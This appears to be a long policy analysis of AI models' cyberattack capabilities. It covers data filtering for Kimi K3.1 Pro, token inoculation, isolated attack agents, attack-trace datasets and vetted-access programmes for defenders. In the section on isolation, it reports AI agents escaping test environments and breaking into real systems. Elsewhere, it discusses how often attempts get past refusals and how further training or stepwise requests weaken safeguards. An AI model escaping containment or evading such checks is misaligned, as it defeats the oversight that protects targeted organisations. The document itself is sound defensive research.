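The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already jointly evaluated K3 in July 2026, comparing it with the strongest American models, whose safeguards were switched off for the test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
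| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model ran its own code | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated company network, steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

K3 never ran its own code on ExploitBench, but it did on a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test. Moonshot's test must therefore be easier in some important way, perhaps because of the hints or the choice of software. ExploitBench's only target, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is unusually well defended. K3.1 Pro's 81% doesn't show that it would exploit four out of five serious flaws in any program. An ExploitBench score for the released model would be more informative, since it could be compared with K3's and would leave plenty of room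 for improvement.

K3 did complete the simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the testing company Irregular, reports strong results on short technical tasks, some involving browser exploitation and memory corruption. Irregular found K3 particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques and at turning partial access into a complete attack.

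The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for the poor exploit score. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so its models' answers would contain little on exploits. If this is right, Moonshot accidentally trained K3 with some attack data missing, which produced a model that did well on general tests but badly at exploits.

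That would count against the idea that general skill is enough. But the explanation depends on an accusation, and K3 also had a large gap in its general skills. A model that completes 13% of Terminal-Bench's tasks would struggle with a long exploit however much it had read about security. K3.1 Pro closed most of that gap, and its exploit score rose even with the security material removed. K3's weakness in long programming tasks therefore seems the better explanation, though both could have contributed.

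### Moonshot's reasons

In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making K3.1 Pro harmless. It also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The announcement came a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, but the reason Moonshot gave was the risk of the open release.

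According to Maier, Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that such abilities should spread gradually. This is a reasonable way to set a limit, because if attackers can already use a better model, they gain little from another one, and defenders have had some time to prepare.

Attackers can't freely use the best closed models. Their providers watch for misuse, can close accounts and, as Saebo and colleagues found, often block requests for exploits. An open model can therefore be much weaker than the best closed models and still be the strongest one available to an attacker. A limit based on other open-weight models would be closer to what uplift measures.

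Moonshot's own test suggests that the removal narrowly met this stricter limit. The released model solved fewer tasks than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while the unfiltered model solved more. The table below gives the uplift on this test for attackers who already have K3 or the DeepSeek model. Like the example at the start, it assumes every model solves the tasks in the same order.

| What attackers already have | Uplift from K3.1 Pro as released | Uplift without the removal |
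|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 47.7 points | 57.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0 | 4.8 points |

For someone who already has the DeepSeek model, the removal prevented all of the uplift, but that uplift was small. If the test has 21 tasks, 4.8 points is one task.

Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could undo the removal by training the model on security material again. If the same figures for Moonshot's unfiltered version are a fair guide, putting back the removed data would add about ten points. Someone who trained the model specifically for attack might do better, and OpenAI ran that kind of worst-case test on its gpt-oss model before releasing it. The section "Token inoculation: marking hazardous text instead of deleting it" covers how well such measures hold up against further training and whether a developer could mark hazardous text instead of removing it.

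### What defenders may have lost

Moonshot's published comparison has no counterpart for defensive work. The nearest evidence comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, whose Cyber Index measures how well a model finds and fixes flaws in source code. The index never asks for a working exploit. It combines three tests:

- **CWE-Bench-AA**: the model audits a real open-source project for a flaw in a described area, then patches it without breaking the software. There are 120 tasks, which Artificial Analysis keeps private.
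- **DeepsecBench-AA**: the model looks for flaws in application code, and its findings count if they match those that experts have confirmed.
- **CyberGym-E2E-AA**: the model finds, reproduces and patches memory errors in 131 open-source projects. The tasks come from Shi and colleagues' benchmark, CyberGym-E2E.

Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the index, up from K3's 41%, and 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, up from 58%. The released model is a much better defensive tool than its predecessor, but these scores don't compare it with the unfiltered version, which might have done better still.

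K3.1 Pro scored 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, so removing the data can't have lowered its score there by more than five points. It had far more room to improve on the other two tests. If all three count equally towards the index, K3.1 Pro averaged about 48% on those two and K3 about 33%, a gain of about 16 points compared with 37 on CyberGym-E2E-AA. The two tests may simply be harder, or they may depend more on the kind of security knowledge that Moonshot removed. A defender who mostly checks web applications would want to know which explanation is right.

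DeepSeek's model beat the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test, 85.7% to 81.0%, but an October version of DeepSeek's model scored 57% on the Cyber Index, below K3.1 Pro's 64%. These results would fit if removing the cyberattack data had limited K3.1 Pro's offensive ability more than its defensive ability. They are only a hint, because different testers ran the two tests, the DeepSeek versions may not match, and the lead on exploits could come from a single task. The models also differ in much more than their security data.

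The Cyber Index leaves out much of defence, including recognising malware, reading logs and responding to an intrusion. Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response later. Removing attack data could harm these skills more than the ones the index tests. Betthauser and colleagues' small log-reading model could barely identify attack techniques until they trained it on records of them, and programming skill would not have taught it what an intrusion looks like in a log. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions on the Cyber Index and on a test of intrusion logs would show how much defensive ability the removal took away, and would need no further training.

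### The UK comparison with Claude Mythos 5

The strongest outside evidence about the released model is *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which the UK's AISI published in December 2026. AISI tested K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated company networks that were better protected than its earlier ones. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

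Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Network | Attempts by each model | Completed by K3.1 Pro | Completed by Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: the model starts inside a small network with antivirus on every machine | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Doing Life Advanced: the model starts outside, with no passwords | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero Energy: no planted way in and no known weakness | 12 | 0 | 0 |

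There were too few attempts for the difference between four successes and two to be meaningful, and the models got about equally far when they failed. On Doing Life, which has 23 steps, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. In July, K3 had usually failed on a network with much weaker protection.

The two-version comparison suggested that removing attack data leaves a model good at exploits, and the institute's results suggest that it also leaves a model good at breaking into networks. The institute did not test the unfiltered version, so its results can't show whether the removal made any difference. It also did not test K3.1 Pro on exploit development, the skill Moonshot had measured. A model can get through a company network by finding passwords and misusing ordinary administration tools, so removing attack data might make it worse at writing exploits but do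 little to prevent this kind of attack.

The institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Any protection therefore has to come from limits on what the model can do. The lack of refusals also helps defenders, since closed models have refused to help with real incident response.

Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would pay roughly $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Real attacks would probably succeed less often, because the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and both Doing Life networks contained a planted attack route.

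### What attackers can already download

These results also raise the baseline for judging the uplift from any other security model, because attackers can now download K3.1 Pro.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was released seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller.

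Open models were also cheaper to use. A long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. For an attacker with many possible targets, a cheap model may be more useful than an expensive one even if it fails more often.

K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, near the short end of the July estimate. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data therefore did not put open models further behind than usual. It may have kept the gap from shrinking, but only a test of the unfiltered version could show that.

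The gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without restrictions. When one developer filters its data, it can lengthen that time only if no other developer releases an equally capable model. On Moonshot's own exploit test, DeepSeek's open model was already ahead of K3.1 Pro, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro had roughly matched Mythos Preview on another. If no other developer had released an open model as capable as Moonshot's, the same 9.5 points could have given defenders some time.

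The next step up in capability would be large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models got through Zero Energy in every completed run, while K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 never did. Faisal reports that the UK institute expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

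## Token inoculation: marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

When Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, it also removed whatever defenders could have gained from that material. Researchers at NAVER AI Lab, part of a South Korean internet company, had already published an alternative, token inoculation, in July 2026. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) kept hazardous text in the training data but put a special marker in front of it, then trained the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the marker was present.

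### Machine unlearning and the WMDP test

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses some of what it learned. Researchers first became interested in it for privacy reasons, after new data-protection laws. Most early methods were meant to erase particular records or facts.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove whole areas of hazardous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The security questions follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to what the intruder does once inside. Experts wrote questions about material close to the most dangerous knowledge, rather than that knowledge itself, because a public test of it would have helped attackers.

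The team also developed an unlearning method, a later version of which is called RMU. It disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on harmless text close to the original. But Li, Pan and colleagues warned that unlearning security knowledge "may harm defenders as much as attackers". They suggested that developers could offer the altered model to the public and the original to approved users. Lee and colleagues wanted one model to serve both groups.

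### How the marking works

The first step is to decide which sentences to mark. For the security experiment, Lee and colleagues used keywords to pick out two groups of example sentences, one practical and the other conceptual or defensive. The practical keywords include the names of attack tools, types of memory error and terms from low-level programming. Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The hazard score of a sentence *x* is

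score(*x*) = cos(*e*(*x*), *p* − *c*)

where *e*(*x*) is the sentence's embedding, *p* is the average embedding of the practical group and *c* is the average for the conceptual or defensive group. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1. A general explanation of what a firewall does would probably score low, and a walk-through of a particular memory error would score high. The researchers marked sentences that scored above 0.20, about 35% of those in the hazardous material.

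This score seems better at separating hands-on text from general text than at separating attack from defence. The practical keywords also include debuggers, packet-capture tools and identifiers for known flaws, all of which defenders use every day. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects how close a passage is to hazardous topics and methods rather than its actual risk, so it can mark harmless passages.

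Next, the model trains on the documents with the marker in front of each chosen sentence. It learns to predict the hazardous sentences like any others, but does not learn to write the marker. By contrast, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues had their model read toxic text without learning to produce it.

The last step is fine-tuning on 2,000 hazardous questions and about 10,000 harmless examples. Each hazardous question appears twice, once with a refusal and once with the marker followed by the answer. The harmless examples have ordinary answers. Afterwards, the model should answer harmless questions and refuse hazardous ones unless the company running it supplies the marker. The marker gives the model a context for the unwanted behaviour, much as a teaching request did in the insecure-code experiments.

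### The cybersecurity experiment

Lee and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. The first stage of training used 20,294 documents: 849 with marked sentences, 4,173 security documents with no markers, and 15,272 general texts from Wikipedia. The researchers had not needed the unmarked group in their biology experiments. They added it here because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind, and the model would otherwise have refused too much.

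| Test | Original model | After token inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous security knowledge (WMDP) | 49.5% | 10.9% |
| General computer-security knowledge (MMLU) | 83.0% | 69.0% |

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Guessing on its four-choice questions gives about 25%, so a score of 10.9% must come largely from refusals and is a poor measure of the model's remaining knowledge.

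The model kept 83% of its original score in computer security, a loss of 14 points that a defender would notice. In the biology version of the experiment, it kept 90% of its score in virology, the subject closest to the hazardous questions. The model therefore lost more of the harmless related knowledge in security, despite the extra documents meant to protect it.

The baselines did worse. One baseline, idkDPO, trains a model to prefer declining a question to answering it, and it left the hazardous score at 51.4%, slightly above where it started. Lee and colleagues report that ordinary refusal training and four unlearning methods either left the hazardous score high or badly damaged security knowledge, but they show these results only as graphs. They also give only graphs for general knowledge, where token inoculation again beat the baselines.

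Marking did better than unlearning and refusal training in this experiment, but none of the baselines deleted the hazardous documents and trained on the rest. The experiment therefore can't show that marking does better than deletion, despite the paper's title. Deletion would have had little chance of working here, because Qwen2.5-14B had already learned much of the hazardous material before the experiment began.

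### What the biology experiments add

The biology results are more detailed and allow a clearer comparison with other methods. These scores are also for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three training runs. The last column combines biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
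| RMU (unlearning) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| DPO (preference for declining) | 37.5% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |

Token inoculation did only slightly better than RMU on this test, but the gap widened when the models had to write their answers. AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers to the hazardous questions and 6.9% of the token-inoculated model's. The RMU model mostly gave wrong answers, some of which still contained dangerous information, while the token-inoculated model refused 87.9% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours token inoculation, because the researchers retrained that model for written answers but not the RMU model.

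The token-inoculated model also refused 30.1% of the written virology questions, almost all of which the original model had been willing to attempt. The model given ordinary refusal training refused more, at 48.2%, but a security analyst would soon replace an assistant that refused even three in ten harmless questions.

The amount of marked text made a large difference:

| Sentences marked | Hazardous biology | Virology |
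|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 40.7% | Not reported |
| 40.5% | 17.9% | 48.2% |
| About 86% | 4.1% | 24.3% |

The model kept answering hazardous questions with too few markers, and its virology score fell by more than half from the original 53.6% with too many. When Lee and colleagues left the markers out of the documents and used them only in fine-tuning, the score on hazardous questions fell only to 36.9%, so marking the text itself accounts for a good part of the method's effect.

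They also tested their central claim, that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it has to refuse. They measured precision as

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

In one test, the researchers' model refused 25.3% of virology questions and 86.3% of hazardous ones, which gives a selectivity of 0.71. The researchers also varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that ended up with more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. The correlation is moderate, but because the researchers set the share of correct answers themselves, it is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of existing models would be. It also agrees with Wang, Finlayson and colleagues' finding that a model needs exposure to toxic text to recognise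 it.

### Who controls the marker

Token inoculation hides hazardous knowledge without removing it. When Lee and colleagues supplied the marker as a provider would, the model scored 80.4% on hazardous biology, about the same as the original model. When users typed the marker into their questions, the model refused slightly more often than usual. The researchers tested only simple attempts of this kind, and say the method needs much tougher testing before anyone treats it as a security measure.

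The design assumes that a company keeps the model's weights private, so it cannot replace data removal before an open release. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of six related defences, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues found that further training can also weaken training-time protections of this kind.

For a company that does keep its weights private, how much uplift the method prevents depends almost entirely on how reliable the refusals are.

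### Quiz scores and attacking agents

The security experiment measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, whereas an attacker would want an agent that can carry out an attack. Li, Pan and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high score doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The first claim doesn't hold for token inoculation, because the model scores low but still has the knowledge.

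Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on both kinds of test for four open-weight models, including Meta's own CWM:

| Model | WMDP security questions | Cybench puzzles solved, out of 40 | Steps completed on guided practice machines | Exploit tasks solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
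| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |

The models' ranking on Cybench is nearly the reverse of their ranking on WMDP, but the two with the best WMDP scores also got furthest on the practice machines. In the practice-machine test, the agents received details of the target and, whenever they failed a step, the result they should have obtained. They had less need to plan, so knowledge may have counted for more. With only four models and such small differences between them, the results are inconclusive, and none of the models took over a whole machine.

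Amazon found a similar gap between knowledge and action. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model showed more security knowledge than its predecessor but did not solve a larger share of 40 CTF puzzles. But safety filters blocked at least one attempt, so the results may understate what the model could do.

Knowledge tests are still useful as a quick first check, at least for weaker models. *CyberCertBench* (2026) notes that the best models often answer nearly every question correctly, and that agent-based tests also cover planning and tool use. A model with no knowledge of exploits is unlikely to write one, but among models with a fair amount of knowledge, test scores are a poor guide to which is the better attacker.

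Lee and colleagues ran no agent tests, which would be useful because their model's refusals might not appear at all when it acts as an agent. The model learned to refuse questions that look hazardous, but an agent that breaks into a network mostly lists files, reads settings and runs ordinary programs, and few of those steps look like a WMDP question. Qwen2.5-14B is probably too weak an agent to show whether the refusals would appear, so the test would need a stronger model.

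### Attack traces

Marking works best when hazardous and harmless content are in separate sentences, but in an attack trace they often share a line. Defenders can use a logged command to see what an intruder did, and attackers can use it to learn what to type, so any marker on it covers both uses.

Most lines of a trace would also resemble the practical examples, since they consist of commands, tool names and output. If the scoring method marked nearly all of them, the result could be like the biology run with 86% of sentences marked, and the model might refuse to interpret logs. A higher threshold would leave more lines unmarked, but the model would then learn the commands in them with no restriction on repeating them.

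The fine-tuning stage suits traces better because it trains the model to respond according to what the user asks. Given the same line of a trace, a model could learn to treat a request to explain the command differently from a request to write the next one. But in the biology experiments, fine-tuning without marked documents gave much weaker protection, and nobody has published a test on traces.

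A related experiment suggests that behavior tied to a marker could also appear without it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that behave unsafely only in a context named by an invented marker. They then trained it to give harmful advice in that context and tested it without the marker. It gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same advice training but not the documents. The reduction did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model, and an ordinary written instruction during training reduced harmful advice more.

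More worryingly for security work, prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the unsafe behaviour even without the marker. O'Brien and colleagues studied behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge, so token inoculation may not leak in the same way. If it does, a leak would be most likely when an analyst pastes in an intrusion log, because the log closely resembles the marked text the model trained on.

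Defensive models that only read attack logs, such as Hammar and colleagues' incident-response model, have little need for a marker.

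## Rules for holding attack data and for access to models trained on it

Token inoculation depends on a company that keeps its model private and decides who gets the marker. Developers can put similar controls around a model built only to attack. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should build such models, confine them to isolated test networks and share only the findings.

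### Training attack agents in isolation

Their argument starts with what an attack costs. Breaking into a company's unusual software used to take skilled people a lot of time, so attackers saved that effort for valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. AI agents make tailored attempts cheap. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *v* when it succeeds, it pays on average when

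*p* · *v* > *c*

If an attempt costs $50 and a success is worth $10,000, the attacker makes money at any success rate above 0.5%. Even an agent that fails 99 times out of 100 is profitable. Small organisations that were never worth an expert's time become worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents that can attack equally well, to find out which flaws attackers will be able to exploit.

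They would place three restrictions on these agents. Developers would test the attack skill of each version and assign that version to a tier, which determines where and how it may operate. The agent would run only in a replica of a real network, cut off from the public internet, with limited tools and a tamper-evident log of its actions. Its findings would go to separate defensive agents, which detect attacks, trace flaws to their causes and repair them. Developers could release those defensive agents to everyone.

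The tiers are the least developed part of the proposal. Zhuo and colleagues set no thresholds between them, and they point out that existing tests omit important steps of an attack, such as combining several exploits. A developer could therefore put an agent that is good at these steps in too low a tier.

### The case against relying on data filtering

Zhuo and colleagues don't trust data filtering because they think most of the danger comes from general reasoning and programming skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code and work out how it fails doesn't need to have memorised an exploit. Much of the software that attackers target never appeared in any training data. An agent with internet access can also look up what the developer filtered out. A filter has to catch nearly everything, because an attacker needs only an occasional success.

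Later evidence supports their main point, since Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both became much better at exploits even though their developers kept security tasks out of the new training. But both models might have improved further with those tasks, so neither result shows that filtering is useless. A filter might be worth having if it delayed an open model's attack skill by a few months.

They also doubt other safeguards. Further training weakens a model's refusals, and filters that judge one message at a time can miss an attack made of harmless-looking steps. Access controls fail once someone publishes, steals or copies the model. Their own attack agents have the same weakness, and a stolen attack agent would be worse than a stolen general model because it would already be trained to attack.

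### Replies to objections

Zhuo and colleagues dispute the view that attackers will be slow to adopt AI agents because the agents are unreliable and might give an intruder away. They point out that phishing kits and exploit tools were also unreliable at first, but still made money when criminals used them on a large scale. Even if agents couldn't carry out whole attacks, they would save attackers a lot of work by automating the search for flaws.

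In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues argued that defenders shouldn't plan on AI progress stalling before the worst risks arrive, and that existing models were already straining their defences. The models released since then have largely proved them right.

Zhuo and colleagues concede more to the objection that good attack agents are hard to train. Records of complex real attacks are scarce, labelling them takes experts, and most agents can't yet use specialist security tools well. Once such agents exist, they add, keeping them away from criminals would be even harder than training them. They doubt that a model's own refusals could do this, and suggest building controls into the surrounding system so that only authorised users can reach the attack skills.

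The proposal also depends on isolation working, and isolation failed several times in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in British government tests. According to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after Claude models got into real systems.

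### Whether the defensive agent stays defensive

The case for a public release depends on a defensive agent learning from these findings without gaining attack skill, but Zhuo and colleagues report no test of this. It is plausible if the findings are detection rules, which contain little about how to carry out an attack. Regression tests, which Zhuo and colleagues also want to pass on, are riskier. A regression test checks that an old flaw hasn't come back, and for many flaws the simplest test is the input that triggers the flaw. That input is a proof of concept, so an agent that learns to write such tests also learns to write proofs of concept.

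Attack findings are much harder to withdraw once a defensive agent has been trained on them. NVIDIA's defensive agent only reads attack traces while it works, whereas Zhuo and colleagues would also let attack agents train defensive ones.

Their own argument against data filtering adds to the difficulty. If general programming skill is enough to produce attacks, an agent that can find the cause of a flaw and repair it can probably exploit some flaws too, however carefully its developer selected the findings. Keeping the two agents separate could still prevent the defensive one from learning the most specialised techniques. A developer could test this by measuring how well the defensive agent writes exploits before and after it learns from the findings.

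### Who holds attack traces

The largest known collection of attack traces belongs to Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 18.07 terabytes of records from 230,935 sessions between March 2025 and May 2026. The records come from people using CAI, the company's open-source program for running security agents.

A rough automatic classification labels 36.4% of the 26 million prompts as offensive and 4.4% as defensive. Many users are professional testers or CTF competitors, so an offensive prompt isn't necessarily criminal. But 20.1% of the prompts show what Mayoral-Vilches calls explicit attacker intent, and practice sites account for only about 0.7% of the web addresses that could be classified. The others include private test networks, but also banks, telecoms companies and governments.

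These records could do harm even if nobody trained a model on them. Users pasted access keys or other credentials into 1,059 sessions, and details such as internal server names into 1,758. Each figure is under 1% of the sessions, and some of the server names belong to practice labs, but a single valid key could let a thief with no hacking skill into a company's systems.

Whoever runs the language model also receives such material, because the prompts go to them. Models made by Anthropic and OpenAI answered about 41% of the calls in the collection. Mayoral-Vilches warns that a break-in at one of a few model providers could expose many organisations at once, and recommends that defenders run a security model on their own machines. A break-in at Alias Robotics, which holds an 18-terabyte archive, could also expose many organisations.

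### Terms for sharing the data

Only partner organisations and selected customers can get the traces. Mayoral-Vilches describes this policy without mentioning background checks or limits on how recipients may use the traces. The company removes fields that identify the user before delivery but leaves most of the redaction to the recipient. It recommends a procedure for removing access keys, public internet addresses, emails, login tokens and CTF flags. A recipient who wanted the keys could skip this procedure, so the company would do better to redact the data before sharing it.

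Redacting passwords and addresses from a trace would also leave the attack knowledge in place, because a model would learn from the order of the commands and the user's response to each failure. Similarly, people can still study the technique in a malware sample that has been disabled.

CAI sends session logs to Alias Robotics unless the user switches this off. The company's legal basis is its "legitimate interest" under EU data-protection law, which doesn't require users to agree first. The organisations whose systems appear in the logs can't opt out.

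Mayoral-Vilches argues that people were already producing these traces, so collecting them doesn't change what anyone can do. This conflicts with the reason for collecting them, that a shortage of expert traces limits security models. If the shortage is real, a collection with about 65 times as many prompts as the next largest security training set would help whoever trained on it, including attackers. Alias Robotics can't easily argue, as Sophos could about its malware dataset, that attackers had cheaper sources.

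Rules for attack data also have to cover where each record came from. Mayoral-Vilches recommends noting which program produced each trace, because a model trained on one program's traces may do badly with another. For safety, it matters more whether the target's owner had agreed to the test, since the same commands can be an authorised exercise or a crime. Zhuo and colleagues want tamper-evident logs so that auditors can check what an attack agent did, but these logs would also be attack traces, and whoever stored them would have to protect them like any others.

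Governments may add their own rules, such as the export controls China proposed in October 2026. Export controls limit what leaves a country, so they don't govern who may hold attack data inside it, and they have little effect on models already downloaded abroad.

### What access controls have to hold back

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how much now depends on who can use a model, and with which safeguards. OpenAI's two Astra models solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had both failed to solve it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

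A real company would probably be harder to break into than the simulated network, because nobody was watching that network for intruders and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary user would first have to get around. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in tests of such attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. In reality, similar attempts tend to fail together, and OpenAI applies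 stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. One answer would also not be enough for a complete attack, which would need the model's help at many steps.

### Programmes for vetted defenders

Under differential access, which favours trusted defenders, restrictions tighten as a model's abilities become more dangerous. A developer might promote a low-risk model to everyone. For a riskier one, it would check users' identities, limit what they may do and monitor them. It would give almost no one access to the most dangerous models. In one version of this strictest approach, a government keeps the model, uses it to test other organisations' defences and gives them the results. This is close to what Zhuo and colleagues propose, since defenders receive the findings but never the attack agent.

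The large AI companies already run programmes for selected defenders. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, and The Hacker News reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is also available only through trusted-access programmes. Anthropic lets people use its public model, Fable 5.1, to look for software flaws, but expects to pass some other security tasks, including exploit writing, to its Opus models.

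OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* set out the terms of the other main programmes. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) identifies which organisations Google admits first.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they can use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing authorised defensive work | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual filters around them | Identity checks, monitoring, limits on use, legal declarations |
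| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved teams whose work includes advanced flaw research, exploit writing or red-teaming | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work | The same |
| Google's Fairwind | First governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Background checks, use by internal security teams only, tracking of staff use, no resale |

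Google forbids its partners to share access. OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into their own products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This can get the models to many more defenders, but it makes misuse harder to spot. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may know less about who is using a model, and why, when access comes through another company. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission.

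OpenAI measured how often its models respond to requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Daybreak Blue version 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue therefore gives defenders almost no more help with this kind of work than the standard model does. OpenAI says Blue is more useful for tasks such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, where the usual filters can interfere.

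These completion rates measure how often a model answers (*c* in the earlier formula *h* = *c* · *s*), not whether the answers work (*s*). *c* is about 63 times higher for GPT-5.6-Cyber than for the standard model. The special training affected skill much less consistently. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber was also worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. On these results, someone who stole a Daybreak Red account would get a model that complies far more often but isn't consistently better at attacks.

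OpenAI has required hardware security keys for all individual accounts in the programme since September 2026, which makes it harder to break into an account with a stolen password. Google requires phishing-resistant logins. Neither measure would stop an approved employee from misusing a model, so both companies also track what people do with their models.

### Evidence that defenders benefit

OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives the most concrete figures. Work on 65 open-source projects produced 1,885 reports of possible flaws and 661 patches, of which the projects' maintainers accepted 458 (69%). Their acceptance is better evidence than a customer's endorsement because they are responsible for the software. However, experts from the security company Trail of Bits helped check the findings, and nobody knows how many of the flaws they would have found with an older model. The patches also protect only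 users who install them.

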